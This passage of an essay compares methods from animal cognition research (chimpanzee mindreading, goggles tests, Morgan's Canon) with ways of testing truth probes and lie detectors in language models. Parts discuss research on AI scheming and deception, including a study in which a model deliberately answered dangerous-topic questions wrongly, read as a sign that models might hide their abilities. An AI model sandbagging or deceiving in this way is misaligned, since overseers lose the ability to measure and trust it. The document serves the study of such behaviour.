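The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every row, because the one that involves knowing starts from the same observation and only adds a step. This is true in general, because a chimpanzee can't observe a rival's knowledge directly and has to infer it from something observable, such as the direction of the rival's gaze. If *s* is the observable sign, *m* the mental state and *r* the rival's expected behaviour, a mindreader reasons from *s* to *m* to *r*. A chimpanzee that has learned to go straight from *s* to *r* will expect the same behaviour.

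This is why more experiments of the same kind can't settle the matter. An experimenter can add a window, a curtain or a second rival, but any new sign that a mindreader can use can also be used by an animal with a rule about it. As Povinelli and Vonk put it, "Control will chase control with no end in sight". Pfungst could use a questioner who didn't know the answer and still give Hans the same sum. But if an experimenter removes every sign of what a rival has seen, even a chimpanzee that understands seeing can't tell what the rival saw. In 2007 Derek Penn and Povinelli extended this objection to all the research on theory of mind in animals.

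In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, the philosopher Marta Halina replies that this is only a version of an old sceptical puzzle called the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory uses something unobservable to connect one observation with another, a sceptic can always connect the observations directly and drop the unobservable thing. By this reasoning, physicists could do without electrons. Halina is right that nobody should reject mindreading just because such a substitute exists. But physicists have found many cases in which theories with and without a given particle predict different results, and the food-competition experiments don't provide a case like that for mindreading.

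Halina also argues, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), that data support a hypothesis only if the experiment could have shown it to be false. On her view, the experiments severely test mindreading in this sense, but not the rival explanations. The experiments could have produced evidence against mindreading, since subordinates might have ignored what the dominant had seen. But if chimpanzees follow exactly the rules in the table, mindreading is false and the results would still have favoured it.

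### The goggles test

One solution is to use a sign whose meaning the animal can learn only from its own experience. Povinelli and Vonk imagine letting a chimpanzee put a red bucket and a blue bucket over her head, and she finds that she can see through only the blue one. She can then beg for food from either of two people, one with the red bucket over their head and the other with the blue. If she chose the person under the blue bucket, her choice would be hard to explain by a rule about how people in blue buckets behave, because she would never have seen one before. The test works only if the colours are arbitrary and she has not watched anyone else use the buckets.

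The goggles test was adapted from a proposal that Heyes made in 1998, which was inspired by a 1975 dissertation by M. S. Novey. Children can pass a version of it. In a 2011 study by Atsushi Senju and colleagues, 18-month-olds wore either an opaque blindfold or an identical-looking one that they could see through. They then watched an actor put on a similar blindfold before someone removed a toy. Only the children who had worn the opaque blindfold looked to where the toy had been, as if expecting the actor to search there.

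The results for chimpanzees were less consistent. In Karg and colleagues (2015), chimpanzees were no more likely to follow a person's gaze when the person wore a see-through mask than when the mask was opaque. But when competing for food, they tried to steal from behind an opaque screen more often than from behind an identical-looking screen that they had previously seen through.

Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles test with a test of false belief in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They randomly assigned 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans) to two groups. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing each ape objects beside and behind a white cloth barrier. The barrier was opaque for 23 apes and translucent at close range for the other 24. The two barriers looked the same from a distance.

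The next day, after a brief reminder, all the apes watched the same video while a camera tracked their eyes. A character in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while a man watched. The man then went behind the white barrier. The character moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. Finally, the man came out and reached between the boxes for six seconds, without choosing either. An ape that thought the man couldn't see through the barrier should expect him to search the first box. An ape that thought he could see through it should expect him to know that both boxes were empty, and so have no reason to favour either.

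Kano and colleagues scored each ape by how long it looked at each box:

score = (time on first box − time on second box) / (total time on both)

An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the second box for one would score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and an ape with no preference would score 0. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked significantly longer at the first box, while the others showed no significant preference. The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.033, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the barrier had no effect).

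This is modest evidence. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, which left 13 in the opaque group and 17 in the other. The two groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first, the other measure Kano and colleagues had planned to use. They point out that looking time has also given more consistent results than first looks in studies of people. However, attempts to replicate the version of the test they adapted have mostly failed with human adults and infants. In the study's favour, the two groups paid similar attention to the barrier and to the object's movements, so the opaque group's preference probably doesn't come from watching the video differently.

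Even if the result is solid, an ape might have learned only that the barrier blocks a line of sight, then applied a rule that people search for an object where they last had a clear line of sight to it. The philosopher Robert Lurz has argued that animals could have a concept of opacity that doesn't involve a concept of seeing. Heyes accepts that this is possible, but objects that there is no independent evidence that animals think this way and that no one has proposed an experiment to find out. At the very least, the apes would have used what they learned by looking through a barrier to predict what someone else would do behind it, and earlier rules about how others behave don't explain that.

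Another possibility is that apes have what Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly call a minimal theory of mind. They would keep track of where someone last encountered an object and expect the person to look for it there, without thinking of the person as having a belief. Animals can similarly avoid poisonous food by its rotten smell without knowing about toxins. An ape with only this ability could pass Kano's test without understanding that anyone's belief was false. Testing beliefs about identity could show whether apes are limited in this way. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other, and someone who has seen each side at different times thinks they are two toys. A record of where the person last encountered the toy doesn't capture that mistake.

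Dogs have failed a similar test with unfamiliar barriers, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. After twenty years of this research, Povinelli wrote that his earlier optimism about finding experimental evidence of higher-order thinking in animals had needed "considerable dampening".

### Killjoy explanations and Morgan's Canon

A rule about gaze is what Daniel Dennett called a killjoy explanation, which accounts for an impressive performance by a simpler process than the one claimed. In a 1983 paper, Dennett used the example of vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. On a generous reading, a monkey that gives the leopard call wants the others to believe a leopard is nearby. On the killjoy reading, leopards make the monkey feel a particular kind of anxiety, which comes with its own cry.

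Sara Shettleworth defended such explanations in a 2010 paper on clever animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, she suggested that crows that seem to solve problems by insight may be relying on natural behaviours or cues from their surroundings. She thought that learned and innate rules could similarly account for chimpanzees' apparent theory of mind. She added that simple and unconscious processes explain more of human behaviour than people tend to assume, so it would be unfair to compare an animal's actual performance with an idealised picture of human thought.

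Many researchers justify a preference for killjoy explanations by appealing to Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. In a survey reported in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, more than 70% of the animal-cognition researchers who responded agreed that the Canon is important for interpreting experiments. Morgan later added a qualification, quoted in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, that researchers may appeal to a higher process if they have independent evidence that the animal has it.

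Philosophers have been more critical of the Canon. Elliott Sober argues that simplicity counts in favour of an explanation only given background assumptions about the particular case. Chimpanzee mindreading is a hard case because it is unclear which explanation is simpler. In *Snipping or Editing?*, a 2016 essay on Sober's work, Kristin Andrews describes how he compares the two explanations as chains of causes. The mindreading chain has an extra link, the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind, so the behaviour-rule chain seems simpler.

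But when many signs affect many responses, an internal state between them can reduce the number of connections an animal needs. Suppose three signs each affect three kinds of behaviour. An animal that learns every connection separately needs nine. If all the signs feed into one internal state, "the rival knows where the food is", it needs only six, three into the state and three out of it. Andrew Whiten takes this kind of economy as a mark of mindreading. However, the internal state could instead be "this rival will go for the food", which isn't about the rival's mind.

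Simon Fitzpatrick rejects the Canon because it favours lower explanations whatever the evidence in a particular case. Andrews and Brian Huss (2014) ask why the sceptical hypothesis should be the default. In statistics, researchers start by assuming that a treatment has no effect because they can calculate how much variation to expect by chance. They have no comparable reason to start by assuming that a chimpanzee doesn't understand seeing. Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich offer a more sympathetic reading, on which Morgan argued from evolution that higher faculties should be rarer because they develop from lower ones. That argument doesn't easily apply to language models, which acquire their abilities through training.

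Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who worked with Hare on the food-competition experiments, complain in *Do chimpanzees know what others see* (2006) that rules about behaviour have an "ad hoc feeling". They say sceptics seem to invent a rule for each new result, and rarely have evidence that the animals had the experiences they would need to learn it. The complaint is fair for the research as a whole, but less so for the 2001 experiments. A single rule, that rivals go for food in the last place where they were facing it, covers the results with uninformed, misinformed and replaced dominants. But it also predicts a preference that the subordinates did not show when there were two pieces of food, so it does no better than mindreading there.

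### Making the explanations predict different results

Heyes thinks both sides have been too vague. Supporters of animal mindreading often don't say how understanding that a rival sees something differs from noticing which way it faces. Sceptics propose any rule they can imagine and ignore well-established findings about attention and memory. Heyes thinks researchers can make progress only by making each explanation specific enough to predict something the others don't.

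In one experiment with people, for example, adults looked at a picture of a human figure in a room and counted the dots on the walls. They were slower and less accurate when some of the dots were behind the figure, as if they automatically registered how many the figure could see. But research on attention suggested another explanation: anything with a clear front and back directs attention to one side. When Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, which can't see anything, the effect was just as strong.

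Heyes applies the same approach to Thomas Bugnyar's 2011 experiment with ravens. A raven watched an experimenter bury cheese in two places, with one competitor visible during the first burial and another during the second. When the raven later had to choose where to dig with one of these competitors present, it tended to choose the cheese buried while that competitor was visible. In some trials, the raven had seen the competitor through a window in a curtain, but the competitor couldn't see the cheese. The raven then showed no such preference, which suggests that it was taking the competitor's view into account.

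But the sight of a competitor might have reminded the raven of where the cheese went when that bird was last around. Memory works better when a reminder looks the same as it did originally, and a window frame changes how the competitor looks. Heyes proposes keeping the window but burying the cheese where the competitor can see it through the opening. The ravens' preference should return if they follow the competitor's line of sight, but not if they depend on being reminded.

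## The tests applied to truth in language models

A researcher who has found a truth direction needs a test for which the rival explanations predict different results, as Heyes proposed for Bugnyar's ravens. In 2025 several groups argued that AI researchers should learn from people who study animals how to design such tests. Most of these groups were discussing models' outputs, but their advice applies equally to what a probe measures inside a model.

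### Animal methods in AI research

*Position*, the paper that recounts Farrer's experiment with chimpanzees, proposes five principles for evaluating language models:

- Design control conditions as if trying to prove one's own hypothesis wrong.
- Vary the test materials, to check that success doesn't depend on particular ones.
- Study how the subject fails as well as how often.
- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the process behind it.
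- Adapt the test to the subject, so that it doesn't fail for an irrelevant reason.

Good controls can take a lot of work. *Position* describes a 2000 experiment in which Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could tell how many shapes were on a screen. A monkey might compare the total area of the shapes instead of their number. Keeping the total area constant removes this cue but introduces another, because the more shapes there are, the smaller each must be. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of displays, each meant to rule out a different way of succeeding without judging number.

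*Position* illustrates its principles with transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 97% of the time when the prompt ranked animals by their real size, 92% with random strings of characters, and 78% when the stated order contradicted the animals' real sizes. The differences suggest that the model's answers drew on what it had learned about animals as well as on the comparisons in the prompt.

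A final version copied a task used with animals. The model chose between neighbouring words from a hidden order of seven and was told only whether each choice was correct. After 60 such trials, it chose between words it had never seen paired and was right 40% of the time, roughly the level of guessing. *Position* concludes that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences. That seems too strong, since a model with the ability might fail a task that has no word such as "bigger" to signal an order. Still, the first version alone would have given no reason to doubt the 97%.

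Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn against both overestimating and underestimating what a system can do. Researchers once concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, because dogs did badly when someone carried a treat behind a screen in a container, left the treat there and brought the container back empty. The container turned out to have distracted the dogs, and other measures now suggest that they do keep track. Language models have similarly seemed unable to add large numbers, partly because they split long numbers into awkward tokens. A truth probe that fails on sums with ten digits may therefore show only that the model can't do the sums.

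*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is about the opposite error. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The paper defines scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers or users don't want. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of a chimpanzee called Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without knowing it.

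Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in research on scheming: anecdotes, missing controls, vague theories and mental language that the results don't justify. In one study, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics after researchers instructed it to. The researchers took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues add that a system deceives someone only if it privately keeps an accurate representation of the facts. Truth probes are an obvious way to check this, so weak standards for them would also weaken the evidence about deception.

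### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein have developed the most detailed standard for internal markers of truth, drawing mainly on decision theory and machine learning practice. They propose four conditions for treating such a marker as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy condition requires a marker to be mostly right about things the model should have learned, because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, which rules out statements such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or "humans have free will". True statements on settled questions also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners.

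Coherence means that the marker behaves logically. If it scores "Paris is in France" high, it should score "Paris is not in France" low, and it should also handle combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent marker's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. But many properties other than truth are also coherent. For example, statements that would be true if history had gone differently obey the same logic as statements that are actually true.

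Uniformity requires the same method of reading the marker to work for every subject, from cities to numbers. A direction that reversed when the subject changed would fail this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is partly practical. They want to read a model's beliefs on questions that nobody can yet answer, and a probe fitted on known facts is useful for that only if it works on subjects other than those it was fitted on.

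The last condition is use, which requires the model to rely on the marker as one relies on beliefs. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. It is often harder to predict how the output should change, because that depends on what else drives the output. For example, accurate beliefs would help both a model that informs people and one that deceives them, but the two would produce different outputs.

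A marker of common opinion could meet all four conditions. It would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and available for every subject. A model trained on human writing would also benefit from using it, since what people write depends on what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point about accuracy and coherence and look to uniformity and use to rule out common opinion, but neither condition does.

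Animal researchers add controls to test rival explanations like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Julian Reiss's view that the support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how serious they were. On this view, a few dozen statements on which truth and common opinion disagree could settle the matter, while adding another thousand on which they agree would provide almost no further support.

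### A thousand statements

Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, half of them true. Of the true statements, 450 are likely, meaning they are worded as people often write them, and 50 are unlikely, such as "No part of Paris is in Japan". Of the false statements, 450 are unlikely and 50 are likely, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Truth therefore agrees with likelihood on 900 statements. One probe responds perfectly to likelihood and not at all to truth. Another responds to truth but gets 10% of statements wrong, whatever their likelihood.

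| Probe | Correct on the 900 | Correct on the other 100 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to likelihood | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90% |
| Responds to truth, with 10% errors | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 90% |

The overall scores are identical, and AUROC has the same weakness. If the likelihood probe gives every likely statement one score and every unlikely statement a lower one, its AUROC is 0.9 on the whole set. On the 100 statements where truth and likelihood disagree, it ranks every false statement above every true one, so its AUROC is 0. A random sample of 50 statements from the set would contain only about five of this kind, so researchers have to build or collect such statements on purpose.

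A score of 0% is also more informative than 50% because it identifies the property the probe responds to. Similarly, the pigeons' consistent choice of "same" for two different icons suggested that they were responding to entropy. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend that animal researchers look for characteristic patterns of error as well as success, which they call "signature testing". A probe that scored 50% on the 100 statements and nearly 100% on the rest would probably be responding to a mixture of truth and likelihood.

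### The five tests

With a control of this kind added, and with the distinction between truth and belief that the concept claim requires, Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions become five tests:

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | A probe fitted on some topics, such as cities and animals, is about as accurate on others, such as chemistry, without further fitting | Its accuracy falls well below the training level |
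| New sentence forms | The same probe works on negated sentences, sentences joined by "and" or "or", and answers to questions | It loses accuracy, or ranks false sentences of the new form above true ones |
| Separation from rival properties | Where truth and a named rival disagree, the probe's scores go with truth | The scores go with the rival, or with neither |
| Use by the model | Steering along the direction changes the model's answers and reasoning as a change of belief would, and equally large shifts in random directions don't | Nothing relevant changes, or random shifts have the same effect |
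| True versus believed | The model keeps what is true apart from what someone believes, and treats an honest, well-supported falsehood as a mistake | Its marker of truth, or its answers, go with what the person believes |

The information claim requires none of these tests, the general representation claim requires the first four, and the concept claim requires those four and the last one. Separation from rivals is one of the first four because a marker could work on every topic and sentence form, and the model could use it, even if it marked something other than truth.

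As with the pigeons, a probe may fail on new topics only because its training set was too small. Before concluding that a model has no general marker of truth, a researcher should train the probe on more topics and check whether its accuracy on new ones improves.

Probes also handle some new sentence forms better than others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes fitted on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". On three topics, including animals and chemical symbols, they worked notably better with "and". The difference may come from the probes, or the model, Llama-3.1-8B, may itself be worse at judging "or" sentences. Checking the model's own answers to the same sentences would help to tell which.

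To test whether a model separates truth from belief, a researcher needs four kinds of statement: true and believed, true and disbelieved, false and believed, and false and disbelieved. Suppose Ben leaves his keys in a drawer, and Ana moves them to a shelf while he is out. "The keys are in the drawer" is now false, though Ben believes it. If every story in the test had this plot, a model could succeed by negating whatever the character believes.

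A model might pass this test in its answers alone. *Position* recommends the word "functional" for such cases. For example, adult meerkats give pups injured prey, but less often as the pups grow older. Researchers can call this "functional teaching" without claiming that the adults represent what the pups know. Similarly, a model would functionally distinguish truth from belief if its answers did, whatever process produced them.

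### Rival properties and their controls

Six rival properties are serious enough to need a control of their own:

| Rival property | Why it often goes with truth | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Likely text | On settled facts, people write the true version more often | Statements whose false version is the likelier one |
| Majority opinion | On settled facts, most people are right | Popular misconceptions that the model answers correctly |
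| Sentence polarity (affirmative or negated) | In a true affirmative sentence, the words tend to belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do | Negated versions, in which the words belong together when the sentence is false |
| Topic or format | True and false items may come from different sources | Equal numbers of true and false items for each topic and format |
| The speaker's endorsement | People mostly say what they believe, and simple beliefs are mostly true | A character who believes something false |
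| Compliance with instructions | Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so the true answer is usually the one requested | A task in which the true answer breaks an instruction and a false one obeys it |

These controls work only if the model knows the answer. If it has learned the misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital, a marker of truth and a marker of majority opinion will both score that claim high. This is why the table specifies misconceptions on which the model gives the correct answer.

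In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built three sets of items in which truth conflicts with another property. One set separates truth from compliance. It gave a model a sum such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer then appeared in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". Another set separates truth from endorsement. It told the model to play a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt said that Nora may or may not state this belief, so that the false answer wouldn't also count as following an instruction.

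Their control for likelihood is less clean. They showed the model earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer to the next question more likely. But under that rule, a wrong answer is also what the prompt calls for. Passing this test therefore counts against both explanations, but a probe that fails might be responding to either likelihood or what the prompt calls for. Brannon and Terrace had the same kind of problem when they held the total area of the shapes constant. Adding negated sentences to a test also creates this problem, because people rarely write sentences like "Paris is not in Japan", even when they are true.

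All eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues took from earlier research failed at least one of the three tests. Their own new probe passed all three. It helped that they had fitted it partly on examples in which the true answer conflicts with an instruction.

In the data that researchers use to fit lie detectors, honest and dishonest replies often come with different system prompts, the instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation begins. A probe can then succeed by detecting the instructions and ignoring the reply. Researchers can fix this by putting a true reply and a false one after the same system prompt.

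The evidence so far does not rule out another explanation, that the results reflect the assistant's usual answer rather than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues reasonably wanted questions the model could answer, so they discarded every question on which the model, acting as an ordinary assistant, failed to give the true answer. On every remaining question, the true answer is also the assistant's usual answer, so no result on these questions could separate the two. The same doubt applied to Kaiser and Enderby's probes.

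*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how compliance can mislead even a researcher who tests the probe in new conditions. Suppose a researcher fits a probe only on cases where a model follows an instruction to answer correctly. The true answer is then always the prescribed answer, so the probe may learn to detect either. If the instruction changes to "answer incorrectly", every true answer becomes a forbidden one. A probe for the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.95 will score 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 when the researcher grades it on truth. The information may still be there for a better probe to find, so this low score does not show that the model has stopped representing truth. The paper recommends fitting probes on both kinds of case, scoring a single unchanged probe in all conditions, and reporting that score beside those of refitted probes.

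There is some evidence against one version of the rival hypothesis that truth probes track majority opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they didn't. The direction separating these groups was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe doesn't seem to detect what people of that era accepted. Scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated if activations vary together along both, so comparing the scores directly would be a better test. The paper also acknowledges that its truth probe may track likelihood or coherence.

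The six rival explanations are unlikely to be the only ones. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example from research on infants. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down. The infants then nearly always reached for the helper. The experimenters controlled for several rival explanations, such as a preference for upward motion. But the climber also bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and in 2012 another group found that the infants' preference depended on which scenes contained bouncing. The original team disputed that finding in 2015. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

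### Would people pass?

Some researchers think tests like these hold other minds to a standard that people don't meet. Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the habit of comparing animals with an inflated picture of human thought. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) extends the complaint to AI. People fall into the trap when they decide in advance that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, then redescribe everything impressive it does as imitation, so that no evidence could change their minds.

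Gilestro accepts scepticism from anyone who names a result that would change their verdict. The result must come from a test researchers can run and must also count as evidence in a human or an animal, and the sceptic must commit to it before seeing the data. Researchers can run the five tests and fix the passing scores beforehand. A sceptic could still fall into the trap of proposing a new rival explanation after each pass. Such explanations are sometimes right, as the bouncing climber may have been, so the fair response is to ask for evidence that the proposed factor varied with truth in the data, and for a test on which it predicts a different result.

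People might not pass these tests. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two" because they respond to a familiar pattern and don't notice that the builder of the Ark was Noah, but nobody concludes that they have no concept of truth. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a failure counts as evidence that a system lacks a capacity only if this explains the failure better than supposing that the system has the capacity and something else interfered.

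A pass on the rival properties therefore shouldn't require a perfect score. The best benchmark would be how people do on the same statements. Mitchell's group made a similar comparison with visual puzzles, asking both people and AI models to state the rule behind their answers. When people's answers were correct, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models did so about 70% of the time. Both sometimes reached the right answer by the wrong rule, but the models did so more often. If a probe scores near 0% on statements where truth and likelihood disagree, though, and the model gets those statements right when asked, the probe is tracking likelihood and shouldn't pass, even though people make mistakes on the Moses question.

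The objection has more force against the demand for a single internal marker. People credit a child with a concept of truth because of what the child says and does, without checking whether one pattern of brain activity marks truth on every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth with different markers for different subjects. Such a model would fail the test on new topics, and it would have no general representation of truth. It might still distinguish what is true from what people believe, though the evidence for that would have to come mostly from its answers.

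### Novelty and training on human text

An experimenter can show a pigeon a picture it has certainly never seen, but researchers can rarely be sure that a test item is new to a language model, because these models train on so much text. Mitchell lists the contamination of tests by training data among the main reasons to distrust high scores, and adds that a model can often piece together an answer from similar questions without having seen the exact one. Gilestro points out in reply that a model such as Llama 3.1 70B is at least 30 times smaller than its training text, so it can't have stored all of that text, but accepts that models memorise particular passages and test items.

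A pigeon that remembers a picture can classify it without using the concept being tested, but a model tested with a truth probe has to remember where Paris is before it can mark "Paris is in France" as true. The new-topics test therefore requires topics that are new to the probe, though the model should know them well. The wording should be new to the model, so that it can't rely on having seen the sentence before.

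Researchers can produce unfamiliar wording fairly easily. For example, "48,713 + 35,629 = 84,342" is true, but few people have written it down. Researchers can also include a story about invented people and places in the prompt, then use the probe to score statements about them. Zentall suggested the same approach for pigeons, combining familiar items in unfamiliar ways.

However, even if every test sentence were new, that would not rule out the rival explanations, just as new icons did not rule out entropy. A language model computes how likely a sentence is whether or not anyone has written it before. Being unable to establish that a sentence is new is therefore a less serious problem if researchers have chosen sentences so that truth does not track likelihood.

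### Looking inside the model

Animal researchers rely on behaviour largely because they can't read an animal's thoughts. Researchers can record and change any number a language model computes, but they may still need the elaborate caution of animal psychology.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance using the activations of a language model whose weights were random numbers. The probe was fitted on the activations for 300 sentences from reviews. The model had learned nothing about films or feelings, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to whether a review is positive or negative. The paper's title refers to a similar result from 2009, when researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while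 scanning its brain. A standard analysis found small regions whose activity seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan divides the brain into so many regions that some will match any pattern by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model. This is a useful control for a truth probe, because a random network has no information about where Paris is. If a probe works nearly as well on the random copy, it must be getting the answers from the wording of the sentences. But passing this control doesn't show that the probe detects truth. A probe for likelihood would also work much better on the trained model, because only the trained model has learned which sentences are likely.

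Steering is more informative, though it can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same output. Disabling one may then change nothing, because another takes over. A direction might therefore seem unused even though the model normally uses it.

Still, access to a model's internals lets researchers change a supposed mental state directly by steering the model. Povinelli and Vonk could never observe or change the mental state that might lie between what a chimpanzee saw and what it did.

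A direction might mark what is likely or widely accepted, rather than what is true, even if steering along it makes the model answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is in Japan. Making the claim seem more likely or more widely accepted could also produce that answer. A researcher could check by asking the steered model whether Paris is in Japan and whether most people think it is. If the direction marks truth, steering should change the first answer but not the second.

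## The first truth probes and the negated sentence

Two methods from 2022 and 2023 for finding truth in a language model's activations are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much can depend on one control. Both produced probes that worked on topics or tasks outside their training data, which their inventors took as evidence that models internally represent whether a sentence is true. When two philosophers later added the word "not" to some of the test sentences, the probes often misclassified them.

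### A probe trained on labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that keeping track of truth would help a model predict text. A writer may well follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by explaining that this is an old misconception, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" with a sentence about other planets.

To look for a sign of truth in the activations, they compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They generated the sentences for the first five topics from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in the number from another element's row gave the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts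 and the opposite of each, then removed any that either of two human checkers questioned.

They ran the sentences through two small models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and recorded the activations for the last word at five layers. Their probe was a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns than a weighted sum. They fitted it on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until every topic had been the test topic.

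The probe's average accuracy at the best layer was 83% for Llama 2 and 71% for OPT, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 2, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, perhaps because the training data contained more about cities. OPT's own answers were right only 54% of the time when Azaria and Mitchell gave it a few labelled examples and asked about another sentence.

With the labels shuffled at random, the probe reached only 62.5% on its own training sentences, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not simply memorising sentences.

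Azaria and Mitchell also argued that the probe wasn't just detecting the probability the model assigned to each sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", yet the probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. But longer sentences nearly always have lower probabilities, and these examples come from a short list that Azaria and Mitchell chose. The list includes two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". The probe correctly gave both a low score, but so would a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score.

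The results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, about half of them true. The probe labeled at most 64% correctly and about 70% as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that it might be labeling any plausible sentence as true. When they raised the score a sentence needed to count as true, the best accuracy rose to 71%.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe fitted on labelled sentences can learn only from questions people can already answer, and it may copy their mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

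The researcher turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and the other in "No" (x⁻). The model processes both, and a probe gives each a score p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

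Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The first term measures how far the two scores are from adding up to 1, which is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second term is the square of the lower score, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Scores of 1 and 0 would give a loss of 0.

Both terms are necessary. A probe that gave every text 0.5 would reduce the first term to 0 but leave the second at 0.25. A probe that gave every text 0 would reduce the second term to 0 but leave the first at 1.

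The probe could also reach a loss of 0 by detecting which text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. Scores of 0.2 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.2, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe's accuracy can't be below 50%.

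They tested six models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative and questions about short passages. One model had trained on most of these sets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, even after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. CCS probes also transferred well between tasks. Those fitted only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the tasks.

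In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model represented the right answers internally while giving wrong ones, but the unfamiliar format may also have lowered its accuracy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the model behaved similarly when the earlier questions were answered correctly.

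### Adding "not"

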